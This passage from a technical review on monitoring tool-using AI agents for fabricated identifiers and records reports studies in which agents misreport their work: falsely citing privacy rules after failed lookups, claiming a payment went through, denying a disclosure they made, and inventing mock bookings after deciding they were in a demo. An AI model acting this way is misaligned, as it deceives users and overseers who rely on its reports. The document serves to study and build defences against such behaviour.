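Nine of the 15 refusals under the safety prompt involved the medical-record tool, which only two of the 30 requests used. With four models and four kinds of failure, those two requests account for at most 32 runs, at least 28% of which ended in an unfaithful refusal. In one, the user asked for a patient's allergy history, and the model replied that privacy and security protocols prevented it from seeing medical records. Two requests are too few for a reliable rate, but the result is worrying for a clinic, whose system prompt would very likely mention privacy.

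Singh argues that the models invented the application of these rules to the particular record, though arguably not the rules themselves, since the prompt mentioned confidential information and medical records are confidential. The models had already called the tool and received nothing usable, so privacy was not why they had no data. A receptionist who reads such a refusal has no reason to report a broken lookup.

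Singh also counted 56.6% of answers under the neutral prompt as fabrications, far more than Sethi and colleagues found. Many of these answers said that no data existed, for example that "there is no profile data available" for a user. That can be a reasonable reading of an empty list with a success status, so the figure doesn't measure how often the agent invented values.

Singh proposes detecting unfaithful refusals by flagging an answer if the payload was empty or malformed and the answer contains a term such as "privacy", "confidential" or "not authorized". On the 396 neutral runs, this rule raised no false alarms, but it missed the one unfaithful refusal, in which the model blamed the limits of its functions. The lack of false alarms is unsurprising, because the neutral prompt gave the models no reason to mention privacy. At the clinic, the rule would flag an assistant that truthfully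 cited a privacy policy after an empty lookup.

### Turning silent failures into errors

A wrapper is code that passes a model's call to a tool and returns the payload. Sethi and colleagues suggest that wrappers could turn unsignalled failures into signalled ones, though they did not test this. The clinic's wrapper would check whether the requested fields contained usable values. If they did not, it would replace `{"status": "ok", "data": null}` with an error such as:

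```
{"status": "error",
 "reason": "no_value_returned",
 "missing": ["identity_number", "haemoglobin"]}
```

Returning an explicit error should work well for single lookups, where such errors nearly always led to honest reports. In the closest test on longer tasks, Kaynar and colleagues changed only the payload. Replacing misleading partial data with a statement that the data was unavailable more than halved fabrication. It also raised correct answers from 42.0% to 60.5%, presumably because agents that were told the data was missing looked for it elsewhere. But the researchers had created the fault themselves, so they knew when to send the message. A real wrapper would have to detect the fault first.

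Detection is easy when a wrapper has a complete list to check against. In *Tool-Existence Hallucination Is Tier-Dependent and Intra-Family Non-Monotonic on BFCL Multi-Turn*, Akash and Gupta studied models that call nonexistent tools. Their wrapper looks up each tool name and, if it finds no match, returns a structured "tool not found" error and lets the model try again. Qwen3 models invented a tool in 14 of 973 calls without the wrapper and in none of 945 calls with it. The experiment did not measure what the models wrote to users.

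Missing data is harder to detect. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) examined 15 scientific databases that agents can reach through the ToolUniverse platform. It confirmed 91 cases in which a call appeared to succeed but information was missing or altered without notice. For instance, an interface might return only the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, and the agent might then describe them as "the records". The agent tested generally disclosed obvious failures, such as a refused login, but often failed to mention that results might be cut short. The researchers chose tests where they expected faults, so the 91 cases do not show how common such failures are.

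Of these cases, 52 arose in the databases' own programming interfaces, before the data reached a wrapper. A wrapper cannot report missing rows unless the interface provides the expected row count. Another 25 arose in the wrappers, some of which left out fields that the interface had supplied, so a badly written wrapper can also cause the problem.

A wrapper may also report an error when a null value is correct. If Ms Keller has never had a blood test, her haemoglobin value should be null, and "the lookup failed" would mislead the receptionist. To prevent this, the clinic's database would need separate codes for "no test on file", "laboratory unavailable" and "access denied".

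### Letting software insert the values

A model can corrupt data even when the lookup works. Hoang measured this in a commercial travel agent in *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents* (ICML 2026 workshop). The model received lists of flights from real searches and only had to present them. Hoang tested four ways of presenting the flights, with 50 queries each. In three of them, the model wrote out the list itself, as a formatted text table, a block of structured data, or a format that the software enforced.

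All three methods corrupted between 11% and 13% of the table cells, with errors including wrong times, shortened names and missing rows. Enforcing a format did not noticeably improve accuracy overall, but it was the only one of the three that handled the largest lists, at 1.5 times the latency. The fourth method sent the tool's data directly to the user's screen alongside the model's text. It had no corrupted cells because the model never wrote the data, and its latency was 3.8 times lower than the text table's.

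A second study by Hoang (2026), *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count*, tested this approach in longer conversations with follow-up requests such as "only afternoon departures". In one version of the agent, the model received every row and wrote out a new table after each request. In the other, the model turned the request into filter settings, and ordinary code selected and displayed the rows. Over 339 requests, the first version gave a fully correct table 45.7% of the time and the second 92.3%. Hoang works for the company that runs the agent, and the study used only flight data.

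Accuracy depended heavily on table size. In a separate test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Hoang changed only the number of rows and ran each version 18 times at each size.

| Rows supplied | Correct when the model wrote the table | Correct when software delivered it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 100% |
| 10 | 72% | 100% |
| 25 | 44% | 100% |
| 50 | 39% | 100% |
| 100 | 6% | 100% |

A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, handled larger tables but still got only half of them right at 198 rows. Most of the wrong tables in Hoang's size tests contained real rows but left some out or included too many. Changed identifiers were rarer, appearing in 25 of 943 tables. In one, the flight code BR62 became BR68. A grounding check could catch a changed code but would pass a table missing 20 genuine rows.

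When a search returned nothing, the model that wrote its own tables sometimes invented flights, usually only one or two rows, while the version that displayed stored data showed an empty table. At the clinic, an identity field that the software filled directly from the lookup would likewise stay blank if the lookup returned nothing.

The same idea works inside a sentence. In *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (2023), Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write references to data fields, which a program then replaced with their values. The clinic's assistant would write `Her identity number is {{identity_number}}`, and the software would insert the number. If the reference pointed to a field that did not exist, the program could print "undefined". The clinic would also want it to print "no value returned" for a null.

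In 20 summaries of basketball games, over 99.5% of these references pointed to the right field. When the researchers instead searched the text for values that matched the data, they identified the right field only 35% to 46% of the time, because many statistics share the same small numbers. References also shortened the time people needed to check a text by 20%. The models date from 2023, so newer ones may well make fewer mistakes. However, the method does not prevent a model from typing an invented number next to a reference.

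*Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) describes a stricter design that closes this gap. The model is told what the value is about but never receives the value. It writes the surrounding text, and a program inserts the value and rejects any of the model's wording that contains a digit. This would prevent the clinic's assistant from writing KX-730441-8, but not "her results are normal". The rule would also reject harmless text such as "she has 2 appointments".

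Values that pass from one tool to another need the same protection. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) describes a GPT agent that had to submit a bibliography with the identifier a tool had given it, `cites_filtered_v3`. The agent submitted `cset_filtered_61` instead, and a check blocked the action. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* describes software that replaces personal data with tokens before the data reaches the model, then restores the real values in later tool calls. Names and phone numbers can then move from a spreadsheet to a customer database without passing through the model. If the clinic handled Ms Keller's referral letter this way, the assistant could not miscopy her identity number, and the software could reject a token it had never issued.

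All of these designs still rely on the model to choose the right value. In Hoang's second study, 22 of the 26 failures with software delivery came from wrong filter settings. If the clinic's assistant refers to Anna Brandt's record instead of Ms Keller's, the software will insert Ms Brandt's real identity number without error.

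## How should an output monitor be assembled and tested?

An output monitor should read everything the agent writes for someone else to use and compare it with the tool calls and payloads. It should run quick checks in ordinary code first. Its false-alarm rate needs as much attention as its detection rate, because honest answers far outnumber invented ones. No published study has tested such a monitor as a whole, so the design below combines separately tested parts with inferences from the test results.

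### Which texts to read

Agents write a lot of text that the user never sees. In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) list seven channels that can carry sensitive data: final outputs, messages between agents, tool arguments, tool outputs, shared memory, logs and files. They measured leaks in three of these, using teams where a coordinating agent delegates work to others. Private data that the task did not require appeared in the final output in 27.2% of runs, in messages between agents in 68.8%, and in shared memory in 46.7%.

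At least one of the three channels leaked in 68.9% of runs. In 41.7% of runs, another channel leaked but the final output did not, so checking only final outputs would have missed about three in five of the leaking runs. The five models date from 2024, and the researchers counted leaks of real data, but invented values can pass through the same channels.

At the clinic, the monitor would need to read at least five kinds of text:

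| Text | Where an invented identity number could appear | When to check |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | The reply to the receptionist | Before she sees it |
| Free-text field in a tool call | The body of a referral email | Before the call runs |
| File | A letter saved for the insurer | Before anyone can open it |
| Memory entry | A note about Ms Keller for later runs | Before the agent saves it |
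| Message to another agent | A request to a billing assistant | Before delivery |

A monitor that reads only the final answer can miss data the assistant wrote to a file. If the assistant replies, "I've saved her details in the letter", the reply contains no value to check.

### Running call and text checks together

Joint tests by the Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes, which test AI systems for their governments, show why a monitor needs the tool calls as well as the text. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports how three unnamed large models handled 12 routine tasks, such as welcoming new employees and handling refunds. Each institute built its own version of the tools and ran every task ten times per model, for 720 runs in all. Between 15% and 58.3% of runs were both fully correct and safe in their handling of data,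 depending on the model, the set of tasks and the institute.

The researchers warn that an agent's final response can hide important failures. Their judge, a language model, therefore read the whole run. To decide whether an email disclosed a password, for example, it read the arguments of the call that sent the email. Most of the tests concerned leaks, but the researchers also found false claims and invented details:

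| What an agent did | What a monitor would have to compare |
|---|---|
| Wrote in a welcome email that the staff handbook was attached, but attached nothing | The email's text and the call's attachment field |
| Sent emails to invented addresses, such as one ending in angsana.com instead of angsanacapital.com | The call's arguments and the employee database |
| Told a customer about internal risk flags, then reported that it had not revealed them | The reply to the customer and the later report |
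| Claimed that a flight payment had gone through, then entered the flights in a calendar | The claim and the page the browser returned |

In the flight case, the agent clicked "Pay" but never looked at the resulting page. It then created two real calendar events with a reservation number and flight times that no tool had shown it. A tool-call monitor would not have flagged the events because both were permitted, and the final message would have looked like a normal confirmation to a reader. Finding the error requires comparing the agent's claims with what the tools returned.

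Bogavelli and colleagues take a similar approach in their benchmark for voice agents. Code compares the final database state with the correct one, while a separate judge scores how faithful the agent was to its sources, because an agent can complete a task correctly and still make up a policy detail. A conversation passes on accuracy only if it reaches the threshold on every measure. A deployed system could use the same rule, so that a reply containing an invented number fails even if the tool calls are correct.

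### The order of the checks

For each text, the clinic's monitor could work in this order:

1. Collect the evidence. The software that runs the tools stores each payload where the agent cannot change it.
2. Inspect the payload. Code looks for empty, redacted or cut-off fields, and for fewer results than the tool says exist.
3. Read the status line, if the prompt asks for one. An answer marked FAILED that still gives an identity number contradicts itself.
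4. Find the sensitive values and run the grounding check on each.
5. Run validity tests, such as a checksum, on any value without a source.
6. Send the remaining statements, such as "Her blood results are normal", to a classifier or a language-model judge, with the relevant evidence and a narrow question.

Kaynar and colleagues also start with the sufficient check that needs the least computation, and their check on the final answer needs at most one language-model call. A low-compute check should end the inspection only when its result is strong evidence. An exact match between a long identifier and Ms Keller's own record is strong enough, but a match on a two-digit number is not.

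Checks in code also make mistakes. The program that Kaynar and colleagues used to recompute totals sometimes rejected correct answers because it got the task's requirements wrong, such as converting a total to another unit. A mismatch in a calculation should therefore lead to a closer look before the monitor blocks anything.

### What to do with a flag

A monitor can prompt the agent to revise its answer, withhold a value, mark it as unverified, or send the case to a person. *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (2026) lists similar options for a suspicious tool call, including blocking it, asking the user to confirm it, and prompting the model to repair it. The choice should depend on how much harm the value could do and whether the agent has the correct value.

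| Finding at the clinic | Suggested response |
|---|---|
| Identity number or password without a source | Withhold it and ask the agent for the source |
| Blood reading that contradicts the payload | Ask for a revision, since the payload has the correct reading |
| Unsupported but low-risk detail, such as a usual waiting time | Show it, marked as unverified |
| Number that belongs to another patient, or a second failed attempt | Send the case to a person |

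When the monitor asks the agent for a revision, it should not repeat the suspicious value. If it writes, "KX-730441-8 has no source", the number enters the conversation, and a grounding check that accepts any value found there could pass it on the next attempt. The monitor must also check the revised answer in full, because the agent may replace one invented number with another or cite a privacy rule that doesn't exist. After a second failure, ordinary code can send a fixed message such as "The lookup returned no identity number."

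*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* also describes labels that show users how well the evidence supports a response. In its tests, 98.7% of claims labeled "Fully Verified" were correct, compared with 71.2% of claims with no tool evidence. The lower figure reflects models' general knowledge and would greatly overstate accuracy for a patient's identity number. The receptionist might also copy the number onto an insurance form without its label, so the clinic should withhold unsupported identifiers.

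### Checking the whole answer or checking as it streams

Many assistants stream their answers, showing each word as the model writes it. A monitor that waits for the full answer prevents this. If the clinic's assistant wrote 200 tokens at 50 tokens per second, the receptionist would wait four seconds, plus the time for the check, before seeing anything.

Checking during streaming is faster, but the monitor has to judge each value before it has the words that follow, which may show whether the value is presented as real, as in "13.2 g/dL was Ms Brandt's result" or "KX-730441-8 is only an example". A mistake is also hard to undo. By the time the monitor has the last digit of an identity number, the receptionist may have seen all the others, and deleting the number from the screen does not help if she has already copied it.

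A compromise is to stream ordinary sentences but hold back any sentence that contains a digit or a string resembling a secret. For a sentence of 20 tokens, the delay would be 0.4 seconds. If the payload check has already found missing data, the monitor can hold the whole answer. The clinic's answers are short, so the clinic could reasonably delay all of them. None of the studies above compared these approaches for invented data, and the timings are only illustrative.

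### Memory and other agents

An invented value can outlast the conversation if the agent saves it or passes it on. *AGENTSEC01-BP03 Monitor for hallucination propagation*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, recommends running a grounding check before an agent writes to memory and storing the result with the entry. If a monitor later detects an invention, the system should flag every entry the agent wrote in that session and tell other agents to discard what they read. The guidance includes no measurements of how well this works.

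Flagging the whole session is cautious, because later notes may build on the invented number. But if the assistant wrote 30 notes in a session, one false alarm would put all 30 on hold. The clinic could automatically release the notes whose values all trace directly to a payload.

Errors do not always spread. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) models a chain of agents that each read the original prompt and the earlier agents' output, and it allows for errors that persist, fade, recover or grow along the chain. However, *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) notes that agents may treat agreement among themselves as evidence that a claim is correct. If a billing assistant and a letter-writing assistant both give Ms Keller's number as KX-730441-8 because they read it in the same saved note, their agreement is no further evidence that the number is correct.

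A search result may also repeat a claim that another agent made up. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) studies claims planted by researchers, which can spread through messages, private memory and articles that agents publish for other agents to find. For patient data, the clinic's monitor should therefore accept only the clinic's own records as a source.

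### Logging flags without collecting secrets

The clinic needs a log to measure errors and investigate complaints, but some unsupported values are real ones the model memorised. A log of every flagged value would gradually accumulate other people's passwords and identity numbers.

One option is to store a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from the value. Zhang and colleagues suggest recording hashes of retrieved text to detect tampering. An ordinary hash does not protect a short identifier, though. Only 10 million seven-digit numbers can follow "KX", and a laptop can hash them all within a minute and find the one that matches. A keyed hash, h = HMAC(k, v), prevents this as long as the secret key k is stored on a separate system. The same value v always gives the same fingerprint h, so the clinic could still discover that its assistant keeps producing the same number. A log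 entry might look like this:

```
{"run": "a81f", "text": "final_answer",
 "type": "identity_number",
 "verdict": "unsupported",
 "fingerprint": "hmac:5e1c90b7",
 "shown_to_user": false}
```

For a blood reading, the entry should omit the fingerprint, since it adds little to the type and the verdict. A reviewer who needs the original text could open an encrypted copy that the clinic deletes after a short period. The masking also has to cover the harness's general logs, or the same number will appear there in plain text.

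The monitor's evidence needs similar protection. The signed receipts in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* contain key facts from each payload in readable form, so at the clinic they would be a second copy of patients' results. AWS describes a memory service that marks outdated entries as invalid instead of deleting them. This helps an investigator trace an error, but an invalid note about Ms Keller would still contain the number.

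### When invention is what the user asked for

A developer may need a made-up patient to test a form, and a novelist may need a password for a character. These values have no source in the evidence record, but the model isn't presenting them as fact. The monitor therefore has to check what the user requested and how the answer presents the value.

| Request | Answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "What is Ms Keller's identity number?" | An invented number with no label | Fabrication |
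| "What is Ms Keller's identity number?" | An invented number marked "example" | Ask for a revision, because the answer hides the failed lookup |
| "Make up a patient to test the import form" | A record for "Test Patient", marked as test data | Legitimate |
| "Make up a patient to test the import form" | A made-up record in Maria Keller's name | Withhold, because someone could take it for hers |
| "Show me how to fill in the insurance form" | Sample entries, each marked as a sample | Legitimate |
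| "Write a story in which a nurse loses a password" | A password inside the story | Legitimate, unless it matches a real one |

Permission to invent data has to come from the user or the operator. In one flight-booking run that Baek and colleagues describe, the booking site would not open. The agent decided it was in a demo and set out to create "mock reservation details" and add the flights to the user's calendar, although the user had asked for a real booking. A monitor that accepted the agent's claim that it was in a demo would have approved this. Payloads and retrieved documents should not be able to grant permission either, because an attacker could plant it there.

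AWS suggests lower grounding thresholds for creative tasks, but a lower threshold would be easy to misuse if it applied to a whole conversation. A user could say that everything is fiction, ask for Ms Keller's number and paste the reply into a real form. Someone trying to extract secrets the model has memorised could ask for a "realistic example" of a particular company's key.

Exempting only the requested sample values, for one response at a time, is safer. The exemption should lift only the source requirement, so the monitor would still compare sample values with the clinic's patient list and credential inventory. The label also has to stay with the data when the agent saves it, or the agent may treat the test patient as real in a later run.

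Developers can avoid much of the problem by having code supply the samples. The domain example.com, for instance, is reserved for documentation, and payment companies publish test card numbers. The clinic's code could generate identity numbers that fail the checksum and so cannot belong to anyone.

### Testing with matched pairs

A good test shows whether the monitor responds to the invention itself. The tester fixes the question, the tool call and the payload, then pairs an honest final text with one that contains an invented value. Suppose that, in N pairs, the monitor flags only the invented text in w pairs and only the honest text in x pairs. The difference between its detection rate D and its false-alarm rate A is then:

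D − A = (w − x) / N

The difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate is always 0 for a tool-call monitor, because it cannot tell the two texts in a pair apart. Suppose that in 200 pairs an output monitor flags only the invented text in 170, both texts in 4 and neither in 26. It detects 174 of the 200 invented texts (87%) and falsely flags 4 of the 200 honest texts (2%), a difference of 85 percentage points.

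The simplest way to get the invented texts is to edit honest ones. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* does this in a benchmark of 1,800 responses, of which 600 are clean and 1,200 contain a planted error. The tester then knows exactly what is false, but the planted errors may not resemble a model's. The alternative is to run the model on the same payload until it has given both an honest answer and an invented one. If it invents a value after 8.1% of empty results, as in the tests by Sethi and colleagues, this would take about 12 attempts on average. After an explicit timeout it might never invent one, in which case the tester would have to write the invented text.

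A tester can produce the payloads by injecting tool failures, but has to confirm that each failure took effect. Kaynar and colleagues set up 2,100 runs with a fault, and in 118 of them the agent never made the call that would have triggered it. The test also needs successful lookups, because most false alarms at a real clinic would occur during those. The honest cases should include clearly labeled sample data that the user requested.

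Simulated users can spoil a test too. In one of the institutes' runs, the agent said it could not find the booking details. The language model playing the user then made up a confirmation number and flight times and presented them as confirmed. If an agent repeats such a number, a grounding check will find it in a user message. In a check of four systems, Bogavelli and colleagues had to repeat 12% of trials because the simulated user made errors. Testers should therefore inspect the simulated user's messages before they score the monitor.

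A search for planted real values, like a search for the GAP benchmark's planted markers, can find leaks but not invented values. El Yagoubi and colleagues' measure has the same limit because it counts only text that resembles a private field on a fixed list. To test for invention, the tester needs a complete record of what the agent received and a value that is missing from that record.

Testers should score a monitor separately on secrets, identifiers and records. If a test contains 990 invented blood readings and identity numbers and 10 invented passwords, a monitor that catches 95% of the readings and numbers but none of the passwords would still detect 94% of the items overall.

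Per-response scores show whether responses containing invented values reach the receptionist, while per-value scores show a developer which values the monitor misjudged. If the assistant gives nine correct readings and one invented identity number, and the monitor flags only a correct reading, the response is flagged even though the monitor missed the invented number.

The test must also be large enough to measure rare errors. If a monitor raises no false alarms on n independent honest responses, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.2% takes about 1,500 such responses with no false alarms. Responses to similar questions are not fully independent, so Sethi and colleagues treated each of their 16 office systems as a unit, which gave their estimate of 14.10% dishonest answers a range of about 8% to 21%. A test with many different tools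 gives a more reliable result than one with many questions about the same tool.

### How many flags would be right?

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms when inventions are rare. If a share π of answers contains an invented value, the share of flags that are right is:

πD / (πD + (1 − π)A)

Suppose the clinic's assistant gives 10,000 answers, of which 1% contain an invention, and the monitor detects 90% of those.

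| False-alarm rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 2% | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| 0.2% | 90 | 20 | 82% |

*HalluGuard* (2026), which presents a hallucination detector, calls a 5% false-alarm rate "stringent". That rate may be reasonable for comparing detectors in research, but at the clinic it would mean that more than five out of six flags were wrong. Staff who review hundreds of false alarms may start approving answers out of habit.

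A benchmark with many errors can make a monitor's flags look more reliable than they would be where errors are rare. The system in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* caught 91% of planted errors and raised false alarms on 4% of clean responses. Two-thirds of the benchmark's responses contain an error, so about 98% of the flags were correct. If only 1% of responses contained an error, about 19% of the flags would be correct at the same detection and false-alarm rates.

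As with the strict grounding rule, false alarms add up over a long answer. If an honest answer contains 20 values and the monitor has an independent 0.5% chance of wrongly flagging each one, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 10%. To keep the rate per answer at 0.2%, the rate per value would have to be about 0.01%. In practice, errors often occur together, such as when the monitor misreads a date format throughout an answer, so fewer answers would be affected than if errors were independent.

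The payload check can help by showing where fabrications are likely. Suppose 2% of lookups fail and the assistant answers dishonestly after 14.1% of those failures and at no other time. Dishonest answers would then be 0.28% of the total, and if a monitor caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 2% of honest answers, 11% of its flags would be correct. If it checked only answers that follow failed lookups, 88% of its flags would be correct. But it would then miss any fabrications that follow incomplete data or a call that never ran, so identity numbers and passwords still need a check every time.

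The monitor will miss some fabrications. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) argues that, at the volume of a large organisation, any detector that misses some errors will let unsupported answers through. At the clinic, a monitor that caught 90% of invented answers would still miss 10 in every 10,000 answers.

### Speed, cost and errors in practice

No operator appears to have published latency, cost and false-alarm figures for a deployed monitor that looks for fabricated sensitive data. The closest figures come from *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a system that screens out malicious users and off-topic requests. In production, it wrongly blocks less than 1% of requests, wrongly allows less than 2%, and stays within its time limit. Malicious users and off-topic requests are easier to recognise than an invented number in a well-formed sentence, so a fabrication monitor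 may not do as well.

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* compares several methods on its constructed benchmark:

| Method | Errors caught | False alarms | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model twice and compare the answers | 45% | 12% | 3–5 seconds |
| Compare the meaning of each claim with the tool output | 52% | 18% | 1–2 seconds |
| Search for suspicious text patterns | 35% | 8% | 2 ms |
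| Small trained classifier | 68% | 10% | 50 ms |
| Signed receipts | 91% | 4% | 12 ms |

Asking the model twice also added about $0.03 per request, while the receipts added no cost. These results come from the receipt system's developer, and many of the planted errors contradict a count or fact that the receipts record, which favors the system. The method also asks the model to label the source of each claim, and models did so in 85% to 92% of responses. The 12 milliseconds probably exclude the time the model takes to write those labels.

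Other published timings also need careful reading. *HalluGuard* reports less than a millisecond of processing per query, but this excludes the time the model takes to generate ten versions of its answer beforehand.

The clinic could measure its false-alarm rate by running the monitor silently for a few weeks and having staff check what it flags. This would reveal little about what the monitor misses. In the example with 2% false alarms, 10 invented answers remain among the 9,712 unflagged ones, and a random sample of 500 unflagged answers would more often than not include none of the 10. The clinic would have to rely mainly on matched pairs to estimate the detection rate.
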